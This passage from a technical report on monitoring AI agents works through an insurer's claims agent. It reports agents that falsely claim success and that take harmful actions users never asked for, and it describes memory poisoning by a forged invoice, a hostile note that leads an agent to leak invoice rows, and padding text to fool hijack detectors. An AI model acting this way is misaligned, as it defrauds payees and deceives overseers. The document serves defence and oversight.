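χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The expected counts assume that both services choose answers with the same frequencies. The result gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the frequencies are the same.

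4. The auditor combines the five p-values:

T = ⅕ Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

The combination gives most weight to the questions that reveal a difference. Suppose four questions give a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.0001. The four contribute nothing, T is about 637, and the combined p-value is about 0.0005. Simply averaging the p-values would give 0.4 and hide the change.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, comparing each with the genuine model and with the other 15 as substitutes. For the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit of 250 questions gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. That accuracy is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate, because the service was genuine in only one of every 16 cases. At the study's threshold of 0.05, an insurer that audited an unchanged model every day should expect about 18 false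 alarms a year, so it should repeat the test before stopping the agent.

A change in settings can also trigger an alarm even if the model stays the same, so an alarm does not show what changed. Swapping one model for another is a large change, but a supplier's update may be small.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for smaller changes by choosing questions on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. When output randomness is set to its minimum, even a slight change to the model can break the tie. They asked 53 services up to five such questions, three times each, every day for 23 days. Eight services showed lasting changes, and one of these changes matched the supplier's public notice that it had redirected the model's name to a different model. An even split gives three identical answers to a question a quarter of the time by chance, so the researchers counted a change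 only if it lasted at least four days.

A dishonest supplier might recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends questions that look like ordinary traffic. The insurer could also resubmit old claims for which it knows the right result, since a question like "Pick a colour" would stand out among hospital invoices. By the time either test reveals a change, the agent may already have used the new model, so the insurer still needs payment checks that work the same whichever model proposes the payment.

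### Memory that an earlier document has altered

An agent's memory changes during normal work, so a new fingerprint is not a sign of tampering. Signing each entry would reveal direct edits to the stored memory by an outsider. But *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that signatures miss the case in which the agent reads a hostile document, summarises it and saves the summary as its own. For example, the agent might read a forged letter in March and save the note "St Anne's has changed banks", with the fraudster's account number. The signature is valid because the agent did write the note. In May the agent could recall the note and pay a genuine invoice into that account.

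MemLineage records which earlier items influenced each memory entry and estimates how strongly. It refuses sensitive actions that rely on an entry if an unbroken chain of strong links connects that entry to an outside source. Ouyang and Hou tested six attacks on banking tasks in a deliberately vulnerable setup. All six succeeded when signatures were the only defence, and none succeeded against MemLineage.

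The method can lose track of a source after several rounds of summarising. In one simulation, the first link had a strength of 0.9 and each later link was 0.7 times as strong as the one before, so the fifth had a strength of about 0.22. A system that ignored links below 0.3 would no longer treat the fifth summary as untrusted.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, avoids these estimates by labelling each memory entry with the channel it arrived through. Anything the agent derives from untrusted material stays untrusted, however the agent rewords it. This extends the label tracking of CaMeL and FIDES from one task to later ones. An untrusted note can determine where a payment goes only if two independent trusted sources confirm the account or the user authorizes that exact payment.

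No attack succeeded against this system in tests with eight models, while attacks that disguised their source succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences. The result depends on correct labels and independent sources. For example, a registry updated from the forged letter would not be an independent source.

Memory can also become inaccurate without an attacker. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. According to the survey, logs of each write and regular snapshots help with investigation and recovery. The insurer could use them to find every note that came from the forged letter and restore the earlier version.

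### Deciding in advance which changes are allowed

To tell whether a detected change was unauthorized, the insurer needs a record of the changes it has approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a model by agreeing in advance to planned changes in medical software.

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorized medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. This is slow for software that the manufacturer expects to retrain regularly. Since a change in the law in 2022, the FDA has been able to authorize a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Its guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

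- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to test each one;
- a protocol that sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, including the results they must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the modifications might affect one another.

For example, the manufacturer of software that detects tumours on scans might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The protocol would specify the test images and the minimum share of tumours the software must find. If the retrained version passed, the manufacturer could release it without another application. The plan would not cover a version that failed, or one adapted to detect a different disease.

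The insurer could write a similar plan for its agent.

| Change | Approved in advance if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It proposes no forbidden payments on 1,000 stored claims and settles at least as many valid ones as before | Keep the old version |
| Reworded tool description | The supplier's signature is valid, the permissions are the same and the agent passes the same test | Disable the tool |
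| New hospital account | Two employees confirm it through a telephone number already on file | Hold payments to that account |
| Higher payment limit | Never | The risk committee decides |

This works well for the instructions, the policy and the registry, because the insurer controls them and can test a change before using it. It works less well for parts that belong to suppliers. The FDA's approach assumes that the manufacturer decides when a change takes effect, but a model supplier might make a change that the insurer detects only afterwards. Suppliers may not explain the change either. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked several suppliers about suspected changes, two replied that they could not share details and two did not reply.

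The parts can also interact. A new model and a reworded tool description might each pass their supplier's tests, yet together lead the agent to choose the wrong tool. The insurer therefore has to test the assembled agent. It needs suppliers to commit by contract to fixed versions, notice of changes and continued access to the old version while it tests the new one. If a model supplier refuses, the insurer could run a model on its own computers, where it can check the hash of the model file.

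### Logs that reveal tampering

The insurer may later have to prove what the agent did, either to an examiner enforcing the rules on record-keeping or to a hospital that disputes a payment. An ordinary log is weak evidence because an administrator can edit it. A hash-chained log makes edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the entry and H is the hash function. If someone changes the account number in entry 40, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the value the log used to compute the hash of entry 41.

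An insider with full control of the log could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes, or delete the most recent entries. To guard against this, the insurer can have a separate program sign each entry with a key that the log's administrators do not hold. It can also send the latest hash to its outside auditor every day, so that nobody can rewrite earlier entries without creating a mismatch with the auditor's copy.

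### Proof of Execution

A hash chain protects the log entries but does not show whether anyone authorized the actions in them. Rhodes and Kang's Proof of Execution, described in a paper dated April 2026, links each action to its permission and to the agent's configuration at the time. It keeps three items for each task:

- The contract states whose authority the agent is using, what it may do, which version of the policy applies and when the permission expires.
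- The trace is a hash-linked series of signed events.
- The replay context contains the captured inputs and fingerprints of the model, policy and memory, together with the tools' input and output formats.

The design separates the component that proposes actions from those that authorize, perform and record them. For the £1,450 invoice, the agent would propose a payment and a gateway would sign a decision to allow or refuse it. If the gateway allowed the payment, a third component, the effector, would send an event to the recorder, wait for a signed acknowledgement and then pay. Only the effector has credentials for the payment system, so every payment is guaranteed to have an entry in the trace unless an API key leaks.

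A validator then checks five conditions:

1. A valid contract authorized the start of the task.
2. Every action that had an effect refers to a signed permission that covers it.
3. No effect followed from a refused action.
4. The hashes, signatures and order of events are intact.
5. The recorded inputs and configuration match their fingerprints.

If all five hold, the system can issue a signed certificate for the task. Rhodes and Kang measured the added time on a single computer.

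| Workload | Direct tool calls | With Proof of Execution | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five-step task | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| 50 parallel actions | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The overhead was about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which is negligible for an agent that takes several seconds to process an invoice. A trace of eight events compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes, but including the captured documents could make it 10 to 100 times larger.

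The validator rejected every trace in which the researchers had bypassed the gateway or altered the events, over 10,000 trials of each kind. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that this follows from the design. The result confirms that the checks work as intended, but not that they would stop an attacker who had stolen a signing key.

The recorder also signs each event before the payment takes place. If the system crashed in between, the trace would contain a payment that the bank never made. The insurer should therefore add the bank's confirmation as a separate event.

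### What replay and a complete record leave open

Replay reconstructs a task from its captured inputs, without contacting the bank again. It is exact only if every step gives the same result for the same inputs. Hosted language models often give different results, partly because the supplier processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests. The insurer can store the model's original output and use it when replaying the other steps. This would show whether the policy check gives the same result, but not whether the model would propose the same payment again. If the supplier hosts the model, the insurer has only the model's name and settings, not a fingerprint of the model itself.

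A complete and valid record can still describe a fraud. If the contract allowed payments of up to £2,000 to any account, the payment to the forged account would meet all five conditions. Rhodes and Kang accept that if a contract authorizes harmful actions, those actions will still receive valid certificates. The record would contain the exact invoice the agent received, but could not show that the hospital had sent it. It also could not show that the PDF converter had kept the invoice confidential, because the trace covers only effects that pass through the effector.

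The record would still help the insurer find other victims of the same mistake. After correcting the authorization policy to require a registered account, the insurer could check its stored payment requests against the new rule, using the registry as it stood on the date of each request, and investigate every past payment the rule would have refused.

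## Detecting deviation in the agent's behaviour

An agent's behaviour can change even when every hash check passes and the policy permits each of its actions. The claims agent can query an invoice before paying it, for example by asking the hospital for proof of treatment. Suppose the share of invoices it pays without a query rises from the usual 80% to 83%. No rule blocks the extra payments, but if the agent has become less careful, some of them will be for treatment that never took place.

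This can happen without anyone altering the agent. Hospitals may have changed how they word their invoices, or the agent's memory may have accumulated notes that steer it towards paying. Long sessions can also change an agent's behaviour. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes coding assistants that still hold the relevant information after hundreds or thousands of turns but no longer act on it. A detector can't identify these changes from a single payment, so it has to compare many actions with a baseline.

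### What to measure

| Measure | A change worth investigating |
|---|---|
| Tools used | The agent opens medical records for claims that do not need them |
| Order of calls | It pays first and checks the treatment afterwards |
| Amounts | Payments cluster just below £2,000 |
| Recipients | Newly registered hospitals receive twice their usual share |
| Approval rate | The share of invoices paid without a query rises |
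| Refusals | The payment check refuses three calls in a morning, when one a month is normal |

*DriftGuard* (2026) looks for changes in behaviour caused by an agent's memory. It records whether the agent chose a different tool, different arguments or a different order of calls. It assesses the effects on security and on the task separately, because a different action may be harmless.

An agent can change how it makes decisions without changing its overall results. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications, but for new reasons that an attacker could exploit. It proposes tracking the agent's written reasoning as well, but acknowledges that this may not match how the model actually decided. The insurer could also track which documents the agent opened before each payment, since the trace records this directly.

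Detectors are weak when they rely on measures that outsiders can influence. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that relied partly on the length of the text that tools returned. In the training data, this text was shorter when an attacker had hijacked the agent. When they added 1,200 characters to the attacker's text, the share of hijacked runs that one detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

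### Setting the baseline and scoring a departure

The insurer should take its baseline from a period in which staff checked the agent's work, long enough to include weekends and month-ends. For each measure it needs the mean and the standard deviation, which describes how much the daily figure normally varies. A z-score then expresses a departure in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

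If the approval rate has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points, a day at 83% has a z-score of 1.5.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, compare each document with others in the same batch, and each batch with other batches. When they score a batch, they leave it out of the mean and standard deviation so that an extreme value does not distort the baseline it is compared with. This matters in small groups. If the calculation includes the value under test, no value in a group of ten can have a z-score above 2.85, so an alarm set at 3 would never go off.

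Boston and colleagues set most alarms at 2 standard deviations, and only in the direction that suggests trouble. About 2.3% of normal readings exceed that level by chance, so an insurer that checked 20 separate measures every day would get a false alarm roughly every two days.

### Adding up small departures

A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but misses small shifts. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, addresses this by adding up departures from day to day. If xₜ is the percentage of invoices paid without a query on day t, the sum is:

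Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 80 − 1)

The 80 is the baseline, and the 1 is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum. The sum never goes below zero, so a run of low days cannot cancel a later rise. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches 10. The table covers six days, all after the true rate shifted to 83%.

| Day | Paid without a query | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
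| 1 | 82% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 85% | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 81% | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 83% | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 82% | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 85% | 4 | 12, alarm |

After the shift, the sum grows by an average of 2 points a day, so the alarm comes after about five or six days. A single-day limit at three standard deviations would be 86%, which none of these days reaches. With a true rate of 83%, a day has a 6.7% chance of exceeding 86%, so the single-day alarm takes about 15 days on average.

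Despite this speed, the cumulative sum gives fewer false alarms than the single-day limit. If the agent has not changed, the cumulative sum gives a false alarm about once in 930 days, compared with once in 740 days for the limit. These figures assume that daily rates are normally distributed and independent from day to day. The usual allowance is half the smallest shift worth detecting, so an allowance of 1 point suits shifts of 2 points or more. To detect a fall in the rate, the insurer would need a second sum that counts in the other direction.

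The agent will already have made several days of payments by the time the alarm goes off. The alarm also shows only that the rate has changed, so somebody has to find out why before the insurer can choose a response.

### When violations are rare

When violations are rare, detectors that judge individual actions can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose the insurer's agents together take 20,000 actions a day, two of which are violations. A detector that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate actions would flag about 200 legitimate actions a day and, on average, 1.8 violations.

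| | Violations | Legitimate actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.8 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 19,798 |
| Total | 2 | 19,998 |

Staff would get about 200 false alerts for every two real ones. At five minutes per alert, they would spend nearly 17 hours a day on the reviews. The share of alerts that are real is called precision:

precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the share of actions that are violations, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The precision in this example is 0.9%, and catching every violation would raise it only to 1%. To get one false alert per real one, the insurer would have to lower the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%.

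It could also apply the detector to fewer, riskier actions. If both violations were among 200 emails to outside addresses, checking only those emails would produce about two false alerts a day.

Published tests can make detectors look more useful than they would be in a firm. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then calculated how their own detectors would perform if attackers had hijacked only 2% of sessions. One detector scored a hijacked session higher than a legitimate one 88% of the time, but at its chosen alarm level it would raise 12.2 false alerts for each real one. Its precision was 7.6% overall and ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how closely the legitimate sessions resembled attacks.

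Raising the alarm threshold does not always help. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from existing monitors on two benchmarks and found that 39% to 58% came from safe runs. The monitors gave similar scores to true and false alarms, so no threshold separated them cleanly. Yan and colleagues instead trained a second system to rank the alarms by how likely they were to be false. This can save reviewers time, but a real violation ranked as a likely false alarm may get less attention.

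### Models that judge another model's trace

A language model can read a trace and judge whether each step made sense for the task. How well this works depends on what the judge sees. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated refund desk with 100 correct runs and 300 that each contain one planted fault. In some of the faulty runs, the agent issued a refund without checking the customer's eligibility but sent the same reply as in the correct run.

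A model with 14 billion parameters that was given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs. It could not distinguish a faulty run from a correct one when the replies were identical. When the same model was given the whole trace and told to check each step, it caught every fault that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the correct runs, but it missed most of the promises that the researcher had added to replies. A smaller model flagged every correct run.

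The judge raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, 45% of its alerts could be false.

An agent's own account of its work can also affect the judge. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations, always with enough evidence to expose any error. The models caught at least 99% of the errors, but some rejected correct recommendations more often when these came with longer descriptions of the checks behind them. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed.

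The same judge can perform very differently on different tasks. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a model whether each action serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of legitimate ones on the AgentDojo benchmark, but 31% of legitimate runs on the AgentDrift benchmark. If 2% of runs were hijacked, 32% of the flagged runs would be actual hijacks at the AgentDojo rates, and 5% at the AgentDrift rates. A firm therefore has to measure a judge's error rates on its own agent's traces.

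Judges are also poor at detecting when an agent wrongly reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judges on customer-service tasks. The best judge rated a false report as more likely to be false than a true one at most 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83%. For payments, the insurer can avoid relying on a judge by comparing the agent's report with the bank's confirmation.

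*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) recommends that a reviewing model have read-only access and belong to a different model family from the agent, since a reviewer built on the same model may share the agent's blind spots.

Anthropic has tested a judge on real tool calls, though in software development. Its coding agent, Claude Code, uses a model as the judge to approve or block actions that simpler rules do not settle. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so text in a hostile document cannot reach it directly. It runs a quick check first, then a slower check on whatever the first one flags. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and that adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%.

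The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A judge monitoring the claims agent could make the same mistake by treating "settle this claim" as permission to send the hospital the full record. At Anthropic's error rates, if two of 20,000 actions were violations, the system would produce about 80 false alerts and 1.7 correct ones on average. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that improvements had lowered the miss rate on a separate set of synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

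### Permissions that follow a trust score

Some systems turn the results of monitoring into a trust score and reduce the agent's permissions when it falls. In Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, the policy combines estimates of the agent's trustworthiness T, its stability S and the current risk R, each between 0 and 1:

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

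The score g sets the agent's authority at one of six levels, numbered 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. If g falls by more than 0.10 between two readings, the policy immediately cuts the agent to the level that matches its new score. To rise one level, the agent needs three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the next boundary.

Suppose the claims agent is at level 3 with a score of 0.54. A burst of refused payments lowers its score to 0.24, and the policy immediately moves the agent down to level 1. The agent then needs three readings of at least 0.40 to reach level 2.

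Shihab and colleagues tested the policy on 100 simulated traces in which the score dropped suddenly and later recovered. The policy always cut authority immediately, while a rule that required three readings in both directions cut it two readings later. They also varied the settings to see how soon the agent first regained a level.

| Setting | Range tested | Average readings before authority rose |
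|---|---|---|
| Margin above the boundary | 0.03 to 0.07 | 9.2 to 12.6 |
| Consecutive readings required | 2 to 4 | 9.5 to 11.7 |
| Drop that triggers a cut | 0.05 to 0.15 | 10.7 throughout |
| Weights on T, S and R | Four combinations | 10.0 to 12.6, with no steady trend |

Changing the size of the drop that triggers a cut made no difference because the simulated drops averaged about 0.31, twice the highest threshold tested. The setting may still matter when drops are smaller. For example, if the claims agent's score fell from 0.54 to 0.24 in ten steps of 0.03, no step would exceed the 0.10 threshold and the agent would stay at level 3.

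A further test confirmed this weakness. When the decline took 5 to 20 readings, the agent had more authority than its score supported for 16 to 19 of the 20 readings in that period, compared with 0.8 readings after a sudden drop. The rule that required three readings in both directions did better, at about 10 readings. Shihab and colleagues suggest also cutting authority when the score stays too low, but have not tested it.

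The policy also depends on each agent's history, so two agents with identical current readings can be at levels 0 and 3. An examiner therefore could not explain an agent's permissions from its current readings alone. The study simulated the scores, tested no real agent and assigned no specific permissions to the levels. It shows how the rule behaves, but not whether a trust score would identify an agent that a forged invoice had misled.

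*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a simpler score that starts at 0.8. Each anomaly reduces the score by 30%, so three in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent loses permission to change data after the second anomaly, and the system isolates the agent after the third. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap to a perfect score, so returning to 0.8 after one anomaly takes 79 normal outcomes.

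This could make false alarms disruptive. In the published example for a bank, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money, and the system counts every refusal as an anomaly. One mistaken refusal would therefore suspend payments, and two further attempts to pay would get the agent isolated. An attacker could delay payments to honest hospitals by sending invoices that cause refusals. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings, which isolated the agent after 1 to 10 anomalies. Each trial included only one legitimate request, which succeeded, so the trials do not measure how repeated false alarms affect a working agent.

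A score should also reflect how much evidence supports it. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) scores an agent by the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate, so 10 correct results out of 10 give a score of 0.72, and 100 out of 100 give 0.96. Each field of work has a separate score, so the claims agent's success in paying invoices would not raise its score for medical records. Without new evidence, a score moves halfway back to a neutral 0.5 every 30 days.

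### Baselines that hide a fault

A detector can only find departures from its baseline. If the claims agent was already failing to check treatments when the insurer measured its normal behaviour, the detector would not flag that failure. Boston and colleagues had a similar problem in a simulated audit, where they planted errors in documents and tested an early system with known defects. The results looked the same whether or not the documents contained errors, because the system's own faults masked the difference. The insurer therefore needs people to check a sample of decisions before it accepts the baseline.

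Updating the baseline creates the opposite risk, that a gradual change will go undetected. Suppose the insurer recalculates the baseline each day from the previous 30 days, while the approval rate rises by 0.01 points a day. Over a year the rate rises by 3.65 points, more than the shift in the worked example. But the baseline trails the current rate by only about 0.16 points, well within the allowance of 1 point, so the cumulative sum would rarely reach 10. With a fixed baseline of 80%, the sum would grow steadily once the rise passed 1 point, after 100 days. The insurer can update its baseline for ordinary use but should also keep the original for comparison.

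### A change in the invoices

The approval rate can also change because the mix of invoices changes. Suppose the agent pays 90% of routine invoices and 60% of complex ones without a query. If the share of routine invoices rises from two thirds to 77%, the overall rate rises from 80% to about 83%, although the agent treats each kind of invoice as before. The cumulative sum would raise the same alarm as it would if the agent had become careless.

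The insurer can check for this by calculating the rate separately for each kind of invoice. Separate rates also help when two changes cancel out in the overall rate, as when the agent becomes less careful but also receives more complex invoices. The insurer can also rerun the agent on a fixed set of stored invoices, with payments disabled and the agent's current memory loaded. If the agent now approves more of them, its behaviour has changed. If the results are the same, a change in the incoming invoices is more likely, though the stored set may lack the kind of document that causes the problem.

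Trained detectors can also raise more false alarms when inputs are new. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on four of five kinds of work, including banking and medicine, and tested them on the fifth. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. An insurer that started using its agent for dental claims might therefore get many false alerts.

### Unequal alarm rates

A detector's average false-alarm rate can be acceptable even when the rate for some patients is much higher. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate claims, and patients with rare diseases account for 5% of those claims. The rate could be 4.8% for them and 0.8% for everyone else, because unusual treatments look abnormal against a baseline of common ones. Hospitals would wait longer for payment for treating these patients, and staff would open the patients' medical records more often.

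The detector just described was trained on data from all five kinds of work, but its false-alarm rate still ranged from 12% to 32% across them. The test shows how much the false-alarm rate at a single alarm level can vary with the material, though it did not compare groups of people.

The insurer should measure error rates for each group by having staff review a random sample of the group's claims, including claims the detector did not flag. Staff would need to review a larger share of a small group's claims, since even zero false alarms among 100 legitimate claims would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. A separate baseline for rare treatments could reduce the disparity, but it would be less precise because it would be based on few claims. Raising the alarm level for the group instead would make the detector more likely to miss fraud in its claims.

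### Evidence from live systems

Most of these results come from simulations. The refund desk, the audit documents, the trust scores and AgentDojo's workplaces were all synthetic. Anthropic's figures on false blocks and overeager actions come from real use, but in coding, which differs greatly from settling claims, and Anthropic sells the tool it measured.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in which the judge decided. The comparison was not randomised, so the users and their tasks may have differed. Another model graded the harm.

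A live trial can also produce too few events to measure how well a monitor detects faults. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that an observer ran for 12 days in a working agent system and raised no alarms. The trial showed that the observer did not disrupt the system, but gave no estimate of the observer's precision or of how quickly it would detect a fault.

Banks have better evidence on monitoring customers. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for accounts used in money laundering. In one month of live use with three analysts, over 89% of its alerts were useful, compared with 61% for the older rules. An insurer should not expect similar precision when it monitors a new agent, because banks have past cases of money laundering to learn from, while the insurer may not yet have any confirmed violations.

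## Choosing between blocking, asking a person and only recording

When a check fails or a detector raises an alarm, the insurer has to decide how strongly to respond. If the £1,450 invoice lists an unfamiliar account, the insurer could block the payment, ask a clerk to review it, or pay it and record the unfamiliar account. The table lists the possible responses from weakest to strongest.

| Response | For the forged invoice | When it has to happen |
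|---|---|---|
| Record | The log shows the payment and the account | Before the payment, with the bank's confirmation added afterwards |
| Alert | A clerk gets a message that the account is new | Soon enough for somebody to limit the damage |
| Change the action | The enforcement point substitutes the registered account | Before the payment |
| Hold for approval | The payment waits until a clerk decides | Before the payment |
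| Refuse | The agent gets a refusal and the reason for it | Before the payment |
| Withdraw permissions | The agent can still read claims but can no longer pay | Before the next payment |
| Stop the agent | All of the agent's tasks end | Before its next action |

A late alert may still help to recover a payment, but not a disclosed medical record. An article published by ISACA similarly separates controls that must run before an action from those that can run afterwards, such as tuning and anomaly detection. It argues that most firms can score a risk or detect an anomaly, but have not connected the result to anything that can interrupt the work.

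### What a false block and a wrong action cost

The choice between refusing and allowing depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, C the cost of a false block, and L the loss if a wrong action takes effect. Refusing costs C if the action was legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Allowing costs L if the action was wrong, so its expected cost is pL. Refusing is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

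p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that delaying an honest hospital's payment costs the insurer £40 in staff time and goodwill, and that paying a fraudster costs £5,000, including the investigation and the further forgeries that a success would encourage. The insurer should then refuse any payment whose chance of being fraudulent is above 40/5,040, or about 0.8%. This includes payments with a 1% chance of fraud, even though 99 in 100 of those refusals would be mistakes.

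This can justify blocking based on a detector that is too imprecise to be useful as a source of alerts, such as the earlier detector with a precision of 0.9%. On an average day, blocking the 200 legitimate actions and 1.8 violations it flags would cost £8,000 in false blocks and prevent £9,000 in losses. The net saving is only £1,000, so a small error in either cost would reverse the result.

The rule has limits. The insurer rarely knows p precisely, and an attacker who learns which payments go through will send more of that kind. The costs also fall on different people, since a small clinic may need the £1,450 to pay its staff. The law also prohibits some actions regardless of cost, so an insurer cannot justify an unlawful disclosure by showing that checking it would have cost more than the expected fine.

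### When refusing is also dangerous

The possible harms are very different for a hospital's agent that orders medication. Suppose a doctor asks it to order an antibiotic for a patient with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If delay could harm the patient as much as the wrong drug, C equals L and the threshold is 50%. The agent's controls should then block the order only if it is more likely to be wrong than right.

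An outage of the hospital's allergy database does not make an order any more likely to be wrong. If 2% of such orders are normally wrong, the probability p that this one is wrong is still about 2%. That is far below the threshold, so following the rule "always fail closed" and refusing the order would do more harm than good.

The insurer should hold invoices while its registry is offline if the delay costs little. A payment can usually wait an hour, and if that delay costs £1 instead of £40, the threshold falls from 0.8% to 0.02%. If one invoice in 1,000 is forged, p is 0.1%, which is below the first threshold but above the second. An attacker may also have caused the outage or timed the forgery to coincide with it, which would make p much higher than usual. Failing closed therefore suits payments and disclosures, where waiting costs little, but should not be the rule for every action.

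Failing closed, which means blocking an action when the monitor can't tell whether it is allowed, can measurably reduce how many legitimate tasks an agent completes, even in office work. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that labels actions as allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when its record of the agent's earlier steps is incomplete. The researchers set it to block both violations and unknowns. One agent completed 87% of legitimate tasks without the monitor and 83% with it. When the researchers removed part of the record, completion fell to 77%.

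A hospital can reduce the danger by making sure that refusing the agent does not stop the treatment. It could prepare several fallbacks:

- The doctor on duty can place the order directly, and the agent's screen shows which check it could not complete.
- The hospital keeps a recent local copy of allergies and dose limits for use during an outage.
- The agent may order one standard dose of a few drugs that clinicians have chosen in advance, but nothing else.
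- The agent can ask the pharmacy to prepare the drug while a doctor confirms the order, since staff can discard a prepared dose.

These fallbacks lower C. If a doctor can place the order within two minutes, the delay might do a tenth as much harm as a wrong drug, and the threshold falls from 50% to 9%.

An emergency route bypasses the normal checks, so the hospital must control who can open it. The word "urgent" in a referral letter should not open it, just as "consent obtained" on an invoice does not establish consent. The hospital should accept only a clinician's own entry as evidence of urgency, and review each use of the route soon afterwards.

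### What an approver has to see

Holding an action for approval lets a firm avoid both mistaken refusals and mistaken payments, provided that the approver can tell which actions are legitimate. Hossain and colleagues describe a case where this is hard. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and the approver cannot see from the request that the file contains the rows the user wanted to withhold.

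The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
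| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen quoted the user's instruction, listed the exact file and recipient, and stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It linked this statement to the recorded steps so the volunteer could check it. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The further gain from rearranging them could be chance, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several intermediate steps, each of the last two screens led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

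For the forged invoice, a good screen would show the claims handler's instruction, the amount and the two account numbers side by side, and state that the new number came only from the invoice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also showing whether the action can be undone and what happens if nobody answers. The agent should wait in that case. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

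The facts on the screen, like those for an automatic check, should come from the insurer's own records and not from the agent. A clerk could also come to rely on a summary that is wrong. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people notice such errors, and name this as the next study to do.

### When asking is worth the cost

The volunteers' error rates make it possible to add approval to the cost rule. Let h be the cost of asking, m the share of wrong actions that the approver lets through, and r the share of legitimate actions that the approver refuses. The expected cost of asking is:

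h + pmL + (1 − p)rC

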